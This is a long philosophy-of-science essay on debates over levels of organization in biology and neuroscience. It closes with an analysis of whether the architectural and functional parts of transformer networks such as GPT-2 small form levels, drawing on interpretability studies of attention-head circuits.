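Biologists have argued for decades about whether natural selection acts only on individual organisms or also on genes, groups and species. They call these the levels of selection, and they usually take them from the textbook hierarchy. Eronen and Ramsey, in *What are the ‘Levels’ in Levels of Selection?*, argue that the debate needs only a much simpler structure of particles, such as animals, inside collectives, such as groups. Both have to interact with others of their kind in ways that affect fitness, usually measured by number of offspring.

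Entities that interact in this way form a level. Any of their parts that also interact with one another in this way form a lower level, and any collectives they belong to that do the same form a higher one.

Altruism is the standard case. In a simple example, there are two groups of ten animals, one with eight altruists and the other with two. In the first group, each altruist leaves 9 offspring and each selfish animal leaves 10. In the second, where there is less help, altruists leave 3 and selfish animals leave 4. If offspring behave like their parents, altruists fall from 80 to 78 percent of the first group and from 20 to 16 percent of the second. Yet they rise from 50 to 60 percent of the whole population, because the mostly altruistic first group leaves far more offspring.

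The philosopher Samir Okasha analyses cases like this with the Price equation, which separates the two effects. Let *w* be an animal's number of offspring, and let *z* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish animal. *W* and *Z* are the averages of these within a group. For groups of equal size:

mean *w* × change in mean *z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average within-group Cov(*w*, *z*)

With the imaginary figures above, this is 0.65 = 0.81 − 0.16. Selection between groups favours altruists more than selection within groups disfavours them. To do the calculation, we need to know which animals belong to which group and how many offspring they leave, but we don't need a general "level of groups" that runs through nature.

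The equation doesn't show what caused the difference. Okasha points out that the first term might be a by-product of selection among individuals, so he also requires the group's trait to be a cause of its success. Biologists also distinguish between how groups affect the number of new individuals, as in this example, and how they affect the number of new groups. We can state all of this in terms of particles and collectives.

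Okasha wanted a stricter definition of levels, one that would exclude tissues and organs. He therefore required the things at each level to be homologous with free-living organisms, which presumably means that they share an ancestry. Eronen and Ramsey object that this rules out too much. It is unclear whether genes would qualify, and a group of vervet monkeys doesn't seem to. Life on another planet that was unrelated to life on Earth could not form levels of selection, however strongly selection acted on it.

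The textbook hierarchy can also mislead biologists about where to look for selection. Biofilms, which are complex communities of bacteria, are neither cells nor multicellular organisms, so they have no place on the usual list, but they may still be targets of selection. Levels also relate to one another in different ways, though the list suggests the relation is always the same. A group of monkeys is just a set of interacting monkeys, while a monkey is much more than a set of interacting genes. Eronen and Ramsey allow for this by requiring only that the lower-level entities be among the parts of the higher-level ones, not that they make up the whole.

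Eronen and Ramsey argue that talk of particles inside collectives requires only parts and wholes, which no critic denies, and does not bring back levels of organization. They accept that biologists may still want levels of organization for a separate question, such as how single-celled organisms gave rise to many-celled ones, and they take no position on whether that notion has a future.

Deflation seems to leave this science intact, and it may open up new cases. But composition and scale alone would not have achieved this. Eronen and Ramsey had to add a relation from evolutionary biology, the fitness-affecting interaction, because composition couldn't give a reason to put two things on the same level. Anyone who wants to deflate levels in another field will have to find a relation there that gives such a reason.

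### Quasi-levels

Potochnik and McGill recommend giving up both the word "levels" and the concept. They argue that levels of organization have been tied to so many unsupported conclusions that it is better to start again with scale, a concept ecologists already use.

The critics use "scale" to mean the extent of space or time that a set of observations covers, or the size of the ruler. In the 1970s and 1980s, ecologists strongly favoured experiments, and most ecological experiments cover a few square metres at most. When pressed, researchers defended working at this scale by comparison with physics. Newton's laws apply both to the balls Galileo rolled a few metres down a ramp and to the orbits of the planets, which are about a hundred billion times larger. In the 1990s, questions about conservation led ecologists to study larger areas, and they realized that different processes often matter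 there.

The ecologist John Wiens found that even the pattern can change with the extent of the observations. He compared the numbers of the same two bird species at two scales. At 10 metres, one species tends to be scarce where the other is common, because they compete for nesting sites. At 10 kilometres, both tend to be common in the same places, because both prefer coniferous forest.

McGill suggests a longer series of ranges for explaining whether a bird species lives in a place at all. At a few metres, its presence depends on which birds happen to arrive, and at slightly larger scales on how species interact. At tens to hundreds of kilometres it depends on habitat, and across roughly a continent on whether the climate suits the species. Each of these ranges is a quasi-level, a range of scales grouped together because certain causes dominate there for a given question.

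Potochnik and McGill give the example of a squirrel about 0.1 metres high and an oak about 10 metres high. The textbook hierarchy puts both at the level of organisms, but whether their difference in size matters depends on what we want to explain.

Oaks produce large bursts of acorns in some years and not in others, which ecologists call masting. One squirrel can't eat enough acorns to drive the evolution of masting, but a population can. The bursts come roughly one squirrel generation apart, about two years, and this interval has the greatest effect on squirrel numbers with the least burden on the tree. Biologists studying how masting evolved should therefore compare a single tree with a population of squirrels. They can ignore the difference in size between an oak and a squirrel when they study how species move north as the climate warms, because oaks and squirrels spread over similar distances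 and the oaks depend heavily on squirrels to carry their acorns.

Potochnik and McGill set out the contrast with classic levels in a table, which in slightly adapted form reads:

| | Classic levels | Quasi-levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Discrete | Continuous |
| Boundaries | Universal | Relative to a domain |
| Basis | Composition | Causal processes |
| Where causes act | Only within a level | Among all scales |
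| Speed of change | Slower at higher levels | Independent of spatial scale |

The first row describes the underlying scale better than it describes quasi-levels, because quasi-levels have edges. The meaning of "scale" also changes between examples. For Wiens's birds it means the extent of the observations, but for the squirrel and the oak it means the size of the organisms. Ecologists can use both, but a claim about quasi-levels needs to specify which, since a researcher can study small things over a large area.

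Because the boundaries of quasi-levels depend on causes, ecologists have to investigate the causes first. Believers in classic levels can use them to predict where causes will be found, although Potochnik and McGill think these predictions often fail. Quasi-levels can't be used this way, but past studies may still help. For example, organisms tend to compete with others of about their own size, eat things about ten times smaller, and catch infections from things a hundred or a thousand times smaller.

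Causes can act across even a good boundary. For example, oaks in one wood may fail to adapt to the local squirrels because genes keep arriving from oaks in many other regions. Two causes may also have similar effects across a wide range of scales, so that neither dominates and the range has no quasi-levels for that question. Potochnik and McGill can accept this, since they never claimed that every subject has quasi-levels.

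### Time scales

DiFrisco (2017), in *Time Scales and Levels of Organization*, defines levels by the rates, or time scales, of processes, drawing on ecologists' work on hierarchies. He rejects composition, spatial scale and types of organization as ways to distinguish levels. He keeps more of the old notion than any of the other critics, because he still allows things to be at the same level. Two processes would share a level if they ran at similar rates, regardless of the size of their participants or whether they belonged to the same whole.

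Potochnik's objection to linking speed with other orderings doesn't directly count against this proposal. She points out that a complex of genes may contribute to a trait within an animal's lifetime but evolve far more slowly. These two speeds don't conflict if levels sort processes, because gene expression and evolution are separate processes. The genes themselves, though, would then have no level. Textbooks would have to drop the phrase "the level of cells" or replace it with descriptions of what cells do at a certain speed.

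A definition by similarity must also account for the continuum of rates. A process that takes one second is similar in speed to one that takes two, which is similar to one that takes four, and small steps like these could take us from a nerve impulse to the growth of a forest. Such levels would be more than convenient divisions only if there were gaps between them, with many processes on either side and few in between. Biologists could measure whether a particular system has such gaps. If they found none, a time scale without levels would serve just as well.

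### Wholes as modules

In *Flat Mechanisms*, Peter Fazekas proposes keeping mechanisms but removing their levels. The usual picture puts a whole on one level and its parts on the level below. Fazekas puts the whole among the units it interacts with. He describes it as a module, a stable configuration of units that is partly closed off from its surroundings.

Fazekas calls this closing off encapsulation. A physical boundary can separate a module from its environment, and so can the organization of its units, for instance through feedback loops that cancel out disturbances. Either way, most of the units lose some of the causal links they would have on their own. The few that keep their links with the outside are the module's input and output units. The module's input is what its input units receive, and its output is what its output units produce.

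A rod cell, for example, has a membrane, light-sensitive molecules, and vesicles that release glutamate. On the flat view, the rod's effect on a bipolar cell is the effect of that glutamate. This removes the puzzle of how a cell can interact with a molecule "on another level", since the cell acts on its surroundings only through molecules. When neuroscientists treat the rod as a single unit and ignore its insides, they only change their description of it and don't move to a different layer of reality. So Fazekas thinks that mechanistic talk of "levels" is about how much detail a description includes.

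On the flat view, there are still parts, wholes and differences in size, but a whole has no causal links beyond those of its organized parts. Fazekas had already argued in *Causation at different levels* (2011) that mechanistic explanation requires this, because a mechanism as a whole must do the same thing as its parts do when organized in the right way. Philosophers who think that wholes have causal powers of their own will reject the flat view. The view also offers a way to understand experiments on whole mechanisms, which were a problem for the mutual manipulability test. Shining light on the retina is an intervention on its input units, so the experiment doesn't require intervening on the retina separately from its parts.

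The account's reach depends on how often wholes are encapsulated. Cells have membranes, but some influences still bypass the input units. Warming a cell, for example, affects nearly everything inside it at once. Ecosystems have no comparable boundary, and seeds and animals enter and leave at many points. If every such influence counted as an input, almost every part would be an input unit, and the module's inner workings would no longer be hidden from the outside. Fazekas says that units are cut off only "to a certain degree", so being a module may also be a matter of degree.

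### Epistemic perspectives

Lena Kästner starts with the problem scientists face in combining observations from different fields into one explanation. A neuroscientist may have recordings from single cells, brain scans and results from memory tests, all relevant to the same mechanism. Kästner argues in *Integrating mechanistic explanations through epistemic perspectives* (2018) that levels of mechanisms don't provide what is needed to fit these observations together. She proposes comparing the epistemic perspectives from which researchers make their observations, and she describes each perspective along five dimensions.

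Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, reports them as follows:

- **Resolution:** the scale, in space or time, at which researchers observe.
- **Specificity:** the kinds of things that they can detect.
- **Point of view:** the background theories and classifications that they assume.
- **Sensitivity:** the particular factors to which the observations respond.
- **Scope:** the portion or aspect of the phenomenon that their methods allow them to study.

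Suppose one researcher puts an electrode into a single rod while another records the electrical response of the whole retina. Their perspectives differ in resolution and scope, though both detect voltages. A third researcher, who tracks how the light-sensitive molecules change shape, also differs from them in specificity. Spelling out these differences shows what each method misses.

Perspectives can overlap. Oleksowicz mentions that someone dividing the human body into systems may assign the arteries and veins to circulation, although these vessels also play a part in respiration. A scheme of levels would have to choose one division or use several at once. On Kästner's approach, researchers can use both divisions and compare them.

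Kästner keeps the idea of "the same level". She says that once researchers have worked out how their perspectives are related, they can place what they observe at the same level or at different ones, and can tell causal relations from constitutive ones, which hold between a mechanism and its components. Relating the perspectives is an empirical task, and most of the difficulty lies there. Two observations can agree on three dimensions and differ on two, and researchers then have to decide which differences count. It is also hard to see how anyone could tell that a rod's activity helps to constitute the retina's response without knowing that the rod is part of the retina. A description of the researchers' methods doesn't contain that fact, so Kästner's approach seems to need facts about composition as well.

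Kästner's approach keeps less of the old hierarchy than DiFrisco's, because a rod has no level until someone observes it, and different observations may place it at different levels. But it covers things that Eronen's two notions, composition and scale, leave out. For example, two laboratories may study the same cells at the same magnification and disagree because they classify the cells differently. Kästner's "point of view" would capture that difference.

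### Are the divisions in the world or in the inquiry?

The critics disagree about whether to keep using the word "level." Eronen thinks it is harmless once people know what it stands for, while Potochnik and McGill expect its old associations to return. As Eronen notes, their 2012 proposal nevertheless has much in common with his. All three rely on scale and deny that causes act only within a single layer.

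The disagreement about where the divisions come from is more fundamental. Potochnik accuses believers in levels of imposing a structure on the world and then thinking they found it there. In a later talk, *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, she says that people have used "level" both for the world and for our ways of investigating and representing it, and that any replacement must apply to one or the other. She also concludes that no single concept can fill all the roles that "level" has had.

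For Eronen, composition and scale are features of the world, though the segments into which people divide a scale are not. Fazekas's modules also exist whether or not anyone studies them, although he applies the term "levels" to descriptions. DiFrisco's rates are properties of processes in the world. Kästner's perspectives belong to the inquiry, but she isn't an anti-realist. In a passage Oleksowicz quotes, she says that observations can depend on our purposes and still show something real.

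Quasi-levels are harder to classify by Potochnik's own later standard. The heights of the squirrel and the oak don't depend on anyone's interests, and neither does the effect of a squirrel population on an oak. But ecologists draw a boundary between one squirrel and many because they are interested in masting. The best reading is probably that which causes matter depends on the question being asked, while where those causes dominate is a fact about the world. An ecologist with a settled question could therefore still draw the boundary in the wrong place.

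If a laboratory buys a better microscope and sees previously unseen structures inside a rod, Kästner would say that the researchers have a new perspective, with finer resolution, and may need to change which things they count as being at the same level. Potochnik and McGill would move the boundaries only if the researchers asked a new question or learned that they were wrong about the causes. On Fazekas's view, the rod was a module all along, and the new images could at most show that its membrane encapsulates it less well than people had thought.

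## What do defenders of levels reply?

Few philosophers now defend the layer-cake model. Those who still want to keep levels make more limited claims, and critics usually reply that what these claims describe either isn't a system of levels or hasn't been shown to exist.

### "Lower than" without "level with"

Craver avoids the same-level dilemma by giving up the demand for a single answer to the question of what is level with what. He credits the philosopher Lindley Darden with a version of the puzzle in which one component is level with two others that are not level with each other. He thinks it troubles only people who expect a single answer.

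Most people assume that "same level" is the basic notion and that we must explain "different level" in terms of it. Craver instead starts with "lower than", which he defines in terms of components. Two things in a mechanism then count as being at the same level only in the weak sense that neither is lower than the other. Similarly, we can say who is whose ancestor in a family tree without first sorting everyone into generations, and two people who are not each other's ancestors may have nothing else in common.

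The relation he keeps is narrower than parthood, since a component has to contribute to what the mechanism does. The standard logic of parts allows wholes and parts that biologists have no use for. Under it, any two objects together make a third, so a baseball team's pitchers and the scattered parts of an old car form a whole. It also lets us divide a dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections.

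Craver ranks particular things rather than kinds. A particular pyramidal cell (a type of neuron) can be below the hippocampus it works in, but this doesn't imply that pyramidal cells in general are below hippocampi, or that cells are below organs. Craver thinks people return to the layer-cake view when they infer the general claims from the particular one.

Eronen would say that Craver has defended composition and still calls it "levels". In their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eronen and Daniel Brooks ask what notion of a level remains once we know what a mechanism and its components are. Craver argues against dropping levels altogether on the grounds that nobody can imagine neuroscience without the idea that things have parts. But Eronen and Potochnik accept that things have parts, so this argument doesn't count against their views.

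#### Is this a dispute about a word?

The dispute between Craver and Eronen is mostly about words. If they studied the same retina, they would draw the same diagram of what contributes to what. Eronen even allows the word "level" as a label for the components of a mechanism.

They could still disagree about how to count levels. Bechtel puts the components of a component two levels below the whole mechanism, which works along a single branch of the hierarchy, but branches can differ in length. Some of the hydrogen ions involved in supplying a cell with energy are direct components of that mechanism, as is a membrane. Others are inside the lipid molecules that make up the membrane. The free ions are one step down and the others are three, so a biologist who speaks of "the level of ions" can't mean a fixed number of steps. Craver's definition lets biologists say that a component is at a lower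 level than the mechanism it belongs to, but it doesn't give them numbered levels that run across the whole mechanism.

A commentator on Craver's paper objects that Craver describes the vertical dimension of levels but neglects the horizontal one. A hedge and a fence may both be a metre high. Neither is part of the other and no mechanism contains both, so on Craver's account they are not at any level. Yet people would naturally describe what they share by saying they are at the same level, and the word may be used mainly to group things in this way.

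Craver can reply that the hedge and the fence are at the same level of size, which is a different but equally legitimate sense of "level". This answers the example but not the whole objection. A neuroscientist who studies a receptor in one group of neurons often wants to apply the results to receptors in another. Craver's levels don't support this inference, because receptors in different cells need not have any significant relation to one another. The inference rests instead on the receptors being molecules of the same kind. Marie Kaiser has proposed that a level also include things of the same general biological kind as some of the system's parts. Eronen and Brooks point out that she has not explained how this avoids the old problems with general levels. It also seems possible to generalize over a kind of molecule without mentioning levels.

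### Peaks of regularity

William Wimsatt's levels do have a horizontal dimension. He describes them as families of things, usually of similar size and behaviour, that interact mainly with one another. A theory of such a family works like a sieve that catches only things of the right size. He never strictly defines levels. He comes closest when he calls them "local maxima of regularity and predictability", an idea he illustrated with three graphs in 1973.

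Each graph plots regularity and predictability against size. The first has equally high peaks at the sizes of atoms, molecules, large molecules, single cells, small animals, large animals, and societies or ecosystems. The second rises and falls at random. The third, Wimsatt's conjecture about our own world, has a high, sharp peak for atoms and lower, broader peaks as size increases.

On this view, we discover that nature has levels rather than define it that way, so Wimsatt could turn out to be wrong about where they are. He also suggests that if we could vary the starting conditions, natural selection and similar processes would often produce the same levels, because these are the most probable ways for matter to be organized.

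He also does not claim that everything has a level. Where the relations between parts and wholes become too tangled, levels break down into what he calls "causal thickets". Researchers then have to rely on perspectives, each an incomplete account based on its own set of variables. An anatomist, a physiologist and a geneticist may all study the same animal this way, and their accounts need not fit together as descriptions of wholes and their parts.

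Wimsatt needs to claim only that things of very different sizes interact less often than things of similar size. A single exception doesn't refute that claim, so most of the critics' complaints about exceptions don't count against him. Craver offers several such exceptions: a louse five millimetres long lives on a grey whale 2,600 times its length, planets draw single molecules into their atmospheres, and gravity affects both the evolution of our species and the tiny stones in our inner ears.

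Craver's more serious objection is that nobody has tested the claim, and it is unclear how anyone could. We would have to decide whether to count only causal regularities or also correlations and facts about composition, and then how to count the regularities at a given size. Things in the valleys between the peaks may be hard to predict only for people without computers, and it isn't obvious why human limitations should be evidence of how nature is organized. In a note beside the random graph, Wimsatt asks whether the scientist has chosen the wrong variables. That may be a sensible question, but someone who asks it every time the peaks fail to appear will never find evidence against them. A fair test would fix the variables and the way of counting in advance.

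Wimsatt answers the charge of vagueness by appealing to robustness. Researchers should be able to detect, measure or derive a real level in several independent ways, so it shouldn't matter much if one of the methods is faulty. This is a good standard, though Eronen and Brooks say it remains an open question how many levels would meet it.

Even if the peaks exist, they may not be the levels in the textbooks. Craver points out that the graphs don't order things by composition, since large animals don't generally consist of small ones. The peaks would support levels of size instead, which is why Eronen can accept them. Wimsatt himself expects levels to break down in the organization of living things, which is what biologists use levels to describe.

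### Levels as a heuristic

Brooks defends levels as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that helps people find answers even though it sometimes fails. He regards the variety of meanings that critics complain about as an advantage, and wrote that defenders may see flexibility in what critics call vacuous (Brooks 2013). He thinks levels draw attention to organization, both in nature and in the research that tries to explain it. He doubts that a single concept could cover both, but thinks several more specific ones could complement each other.

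Brooks also argues that critics blame biologists for a view they don't hold. Blood, for instance, is classified as a tissue, but it contains water and vitamins as well as cells. According to the encyclopedia entry, many biological writers acknowledge such exceptions, and some deliberately use "organism" loosely enough to cover both single-celled and multicellular creatures.

Brooks and Eronen (2018), in *The significance of 'levels of organisation' for scientific research*, recommend levels as a way to structure scientific problems. For example, researchers can take a system apart and then relate the parts to what the whole does. A researcher who gets stuck can also move to a different level, by looking at different things or trying different methods and models. They mention systems biology, where researchers turned from single components to the dynamics of a whole system.

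Eronen is the leading deflationist, but he can co-author the heuristic defence without contradicting himself. Deflation is a view about what in nature the word "level" could refer to, while the heuristic defence is about how using the word helps researchers. Eronen can hold that nature contains only composition and scale, and also that asking about levels leads people to notice them.

Deflationists want people to say which of the better-defined notions they mean, whereas Brooks and Eronen call the ambiguity of levels "vital" to the concept's flexibility. The best way to combine the two views is probably to apply them at different stages of an investigation. A vague question such as "what is going on at other levels?" can start one, but when researchers report an answer, they should make clear whether it is about parts, size or something else.

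#### Potochnik's answer

Potochnik doubts that levels add anything in these examples. To take a system apart, researchers need to know its parts and how they contribute to the whole, and they can investigate both without sorting the parts into levels. She agrees that looking at new things or trying new methods can help, but someone can do this, and resist reductionism too, without supposing that nature has levels. The second example also seems weaker than the first because, if "another level" can mean a larger system, a smaller part or a different kind of model, the advice to try another level is not much more specific than the advice to try something else.

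Defenders sometimes compare "level" with "gene", a word biologists have used successfully even though it can mean a stretch of DNA or the genetic basis of some trait. Potochnik replies that genes in one sense or another have been central to many theories and experiments, and she sees no evidence that levels have been.

She also fears that people will take the heuristic literally. For example, in 2008 the ecologist William Lidicker described living systems as making up a "pyramid of life". Philosophers who specialize in the subject have been confused too. In 2007 Craver and Bechtel treated levels of mechanisms as a kind of part-whole level, though both later carefully distinguished the two. These cases show that the mistake happens, but not how often, and the careful textbooks that Brooks has in mind are evidence against her worry.

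Potochnik's deeper worry is that the heuristic misleads people. It encourages them to expect well-ordered systems that outside influences seldom disturb, while she is struck by how often such influences shape what happens locally. She admits that she is an outlier here. She also thinks that a habit of looking for levels may keep people from trying other heuristics. For example, biologists could look for networks, which would prepare them for influences from far away. Or they could ask how much each phenomenon depends on scale and, separately, how much it depends on what things are made of. She imagines a biology textbook arranged by the scales at which different influences dominate.

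She grants that people can try these alternatives without giving up levels. Whether levels crowd them out depends on how people learn and do research, and would have to be tested by comparison. One group of students could learn from a textbook arranged by levels and another could learn the same material from one arranged by scale, and both groups could then make predictions about unfamiliar systems.

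### Real levels with no fundamental one

Gualtiero Piccinini defends levels as part of nature, not just as an aid to research. In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, where he summarizes an argument from his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020), he denies that any level is more fundamental than the others. He says a whole is what stays the same through certain changes in its parts. For example, a ship remains the same ship over a short period even if a few planks change, because it keeps enough of its parts and their properties.

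Piccinini holds that the properties of a whole are aspects of the properties of its parts. Together, the parts of the ship do everything the ship does, along with many things it doesn't do, such as holding one another together. What the ship does is therefore an aspect of what its parts do, and an aspect of something is neither more nor less fundamental than the thing itself.

Piccinini uses this to solve a well-known problem about causes. If the parts of a brain are enough to cause an action, a mental property of the whole brain seems to contribute nothing. On his view, the mental property is one aspect of what the parts are doing, so it can cause the action without being an additional cause. The same aspect can also occur in mechanisms of different types, which is how multiple realization is possible. Since psychologists study aspects of what brains do, they can't fully understand their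 subject without neuroscience.

This helps against the belief that lower levels are better or more real, which Potochnik and McGill also reject, but it does less to show that levels exist. The critics already agree that ships and brains exist and have properties. Piccinini explains how a whole is related to its own parts, but not what would put the parts of two different wholes in the same layer. He also defines realization as a relation between the properties of a whole and those of its parts, so his account needs some adjustment for properties like camouflage, which depend partly on things outside the animal.

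### Do the levels depend on what we ask?

Mechanists hold that what counts as a component depends on what the mechanism is for. Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past blood that carried waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought the heart was a pump, which made its muscles important. Some philosophers, including Craver, hold that such functions depend on the explainer's perspective and that the world contains only causes and effects.

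Joe Dewhurst and Alistair Isaac argue in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (2020) that someone who thinks functions depend on perspective can't also hold that a mechanism's levels exist independently of perspective. On their account, mechanists use a function to pick out the relevant causal interactions. Many mechanists hold that causes act only within a level, so the things that interact must be on the same level. Mechanists then fill in the rest of the hierarchy by looking for the components of those things and the larger things they make up. A different function can pick out different interactions, and so give a different hierarchy. A grandfather clock, for example, has one set of relevant parts as a timekeeper and another as a doorstop.

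Craver could reply that there is still a fact about the levels once we have chosen which phenomenon to explain. In *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, Dewhurst and Isaac (2021) argue against this more careful view, though they don't attribute it to any particular philosopher. They argue that two hierarchies can conflict even when they explain a single phenomenon.

Their example is the firing of one neuron as part of a computation in the brain. Usually another neuron triggers the firing by releasing chemicals across a synapse. The two neurons interact, so they share a level. But neurons can also affect each other by ephaptic coupling, in which a group of neurons creates an electromagnetic field that alters the timing of another neuron's firing. The field and the neuron it affects interact, so they share a level, while the neurons that create the field are one level down. If the neuron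 that sends the chemical signal also helps to create the field, it is both at the same level as the receiving neuron and below it.

Ephaptic coupling does occur. In an experiment that Dewhurst and Isaac cite, Chiang and colleagues (2019) cut through hippocampal tissue so that signals couldn't cross by synapses, and slow waves of activity still spread across the cut. A computer model showed how electric fields could explain this. But the example works only if ephaptic coupling contributes to normal computation, and scientists still disagree about how much it matters in a healthy brain.

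The conflict also requires the principle that interacting things must be at the same level. Dewhurst and Isaac acknowledge that one could instead read the principle as a limit on what can cause what once we know the parts, but they prefer their own reading. Eronen rejects the principle except as applied to a mechanism and its own components. Without the principle, the sending neuron is below the field it helps to create, the receiving neuron interacts with both, and there is no contradiction. This is the same-level dilemma, with the receiving neuron in place of the cone, the field in place of the rod, and the sending neuron in place of the sodium channel in that rod.

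A neuron that helps create a field and also responds to it is a harder case, because a whole seems to act on its own component. But Craver sorts activities into levels, so he can say that the neuron's firing at one moment contributes to the field, which then affects a separate firing later.

The argument works against anyone who believes that each mechanism has its own set of layers, but not against Craver's bare "lower than" relation. Piccinini, with Corey Maley, ties functions to objective goals such as survival, so his functions don't vary with the explainer's interests. This gives him a reply to the 2020 argument but not to the 2021 one, which doesn't depend on the premise that functions vary with perspective.

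### What a defender has to show

Potochnik puts the burden of proof on those who believe in levels and asks scientists to investigate whether a system has levels before drawing conclusions from them. What a defender has to show depends on how much they want to infer from levels.

Someone who says only that one activity is at a lower level than another needs only to show that the first is a component of the second. Someone who says that two things are at the same level, and draws a conclusion from that, needs a rule for assigning levels that doesn't assume the conclusion. For example, a researcher who claims that things at one level interact mostly with each other can't use those interactions to assign the levels. The researcher should assign levels by some other property and then measure the interactions.

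The levels must also add to what we could learn without them. If parts at the same proposed level interact more than parts at different levels, the reason may only be that they are similar in size, are of the same kind or belong to the same larger component. A defender would have to compare pairs that are alike in these respects and show that the level still makes a difference. If it doesn't, "level" is a label for size, kind or composition, as the deflationists say. The result should also hold under more than one method of measurement. If the levels change with the question, the defender should state the question.

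Someone who defends levels purely as a heuristic doesn't have to show any of this about the system. The relevant evidence is about whether researchers discover more, or make fewer mistakes, when they think in terms of levels rather than parts and scales.

Protein structure, which Potochnik allows as a possible exception, suggests what a successful account of levels would look like. Biologists distinguish the sequence of amino acids, local shapes such as helices, the fold of a whole chain, and the arrangement of several chains. A chemist who learns that a stretch of an unfamiliar protein is a helix can apply much of what is known about helices in other proteins. But we learn very little about a thing from being told that it is one level below an organism, since it could be a whale's heart or the membrane of a yeast cell.

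## Do the parts of a neural network form levels?

A neural network has two kinds of parts. The architectural parts are the weights (the connection strengths), the matrices that hold them, the attention heads and the layers. Designers lay these out before training, which changes the values of the weights but not how many there are or where they belong. The functional parts take shape during training, and researchers identify them by what they do. Examples are a group of heads that finds the right name in a sentence and a feature that represents legal language. The critics' case against levels mostly fails for architectural parts but mostly succeeds for functional ones.

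### Parts fixed by the design

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. So weights make up matrices, four matrices make up a head, 12 heads make up an attention block, and an attention block and an MLP block make up a layer.

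Potochnik and McGill raised two objections to levels in nature. Wholes of one kind can have different kinds of parts, as organisms such as whales and yeast do, and a single whole can have parts from several levels, as a tissue does. The first objection fails for GPT-2 small, because every head has a value matrix and every layer has an attention block. The design also provides a same-level criterion that can be applied without experiments. Two parts share a level if the program defines them as the same type.

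The second complaint is stronger, because a few items don't fit the series. A bias is a learned number that the network adds after multiplying by a matrix. The twelve heads of an attention block share one list of output biases, so the block consists of heads plus some numbers that belong to no head. Programmers often treat a bias as an extra row in a matrix, which removes most of these cases but not the shared list, because nothing determines how to divide it among the heads.

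Normalization steps, which rescale a token's vector before each block, have learned numbers that belong directly to the layer. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, belongs directly to the whole network, while a head's value matrix is nested four steps deeper. Guttman's ecosystem similarly has both populations and single molecules among its parts. But a transformer has few such exceptions, and anyone can list them by reading the program.

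Mixture-of-experts layers, which many current models use, are a larger exception. They replace the single MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Some models combine these with ordinary layers, so two layers of the same network can have different kinds of parts. Networks with different designs differ even more. An image classifier built from filters, for example, has no attention heads. Asking whether a filter is at the same level as an attention head is like asking whether a human brain is at the same level as a glacier, which Eronen says makes little sense.

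Skip connections, which carry a token's vector past a block unchanged, raise a different problem. They have no weights, so it is hard to count them as parts, but they allow the same network to be divided in more than one way. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three ways to divide it. The first has a single residual stream that every block reads from and adds to. The second has a separate connection from each block to every later one. The third separates every path from input to output. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through or around each of the 24 blocks, which gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million. All three divisions describe the same computation, but a connection between two particular blocks is a distinct item only in the second and third. The choice of division affects what an experimenter can switch off, but it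 does not affect the hierarchy of weights, matrices and heads.

A transformer has levels of composition by design, with some exceptions, but they don't support everything people have wanted to infer from levels. Wimsatt expected things at one level to interact mainly with each other, and Craver and Bechtel once held that causes act only within a level. But heads in the same layer can't affect each other while the network processes a text, because they all read the residual stream before any of them has added to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 small that altered two heads in one layer and measured how other heads responded. The experiment had to leave out two other heads of the same circuit because they were in that layer, so the change could not reach them.

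Knowing that a component is an attention head still tells us a good deal, including its size, its inputs and its ability to move information between tokens, which MLP blocks lack. It doesn't tell us what the head does in the trained network.

### The same-level dilemma in a circuit

Researchers find out what attention heads do by treating the trained network as a mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) argues that deep networks are nested, multilevel mechanisms much like those that philosophers of neuroscience describe, with neurons, circuits, features and layers as candidate parts. Researchers break a task into smaller operations, look for the parts that carry out each one, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their work.

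Rabiza's main example from image recognition is a 2021 study of the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families and traced how earlier families feed later ones. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy this arrangement, and the artificial curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence that the families contribute to detecting curves. But the line detectors and the curve detectors they feed are both components of the curve-detecting circuit. The line detectors come earlier in the processing but are not parts of the curve detectors, so this evidence doesn't put them at a lower mechanistic level.

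Rabiza recognizes that a strict mechanist might not count a network as a mechanism, because computers usually simulate its neurons by multiplying matrices, with no physical device for each neuron. Rabiza answers that we can describe a mechanism by its functions and leave out some of its physical structure. That seems right, but it means that a "part" of a network is a part of a computation, so we can't settle whether one thing is part of another by looking at where they are in the machine.

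The best-known circuit in a language model makes a good test case for Eronen's dilemma. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name (here, Mary) to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. They traced this to 26 heads in seven classes, which do the main work in three steps:

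1. Some heads detect that John's name has occurred twice and register where it first occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from John.
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Let M be this circuit, let C1 be head 9.9, a name mover, and C2 be head 8.6, an S-inhibition head. The first number in a head's name is its layer, counting from zero. Let S1 be the value-output matrix of head 9.9, the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a token.

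All three seem to pass the mutual manipulability test. When Wang and colleagues replaced what head 9.9 sends directly to the output with what it sends on a sentence about three unrelated people, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. Changing the names in the sentence also changes what the head copies. Replacing the signal from head 8.6 to the name movers in the same way lowered the preference too. Everything head 9.9 adds to the residual stream passes through the matrix, so setting the matrix to zero would remove the head's contribution. Changing the sentence doesn't change the matrix's weights, but it does change the matrix's output, which is the relevant change because Craver's levels rank activities.

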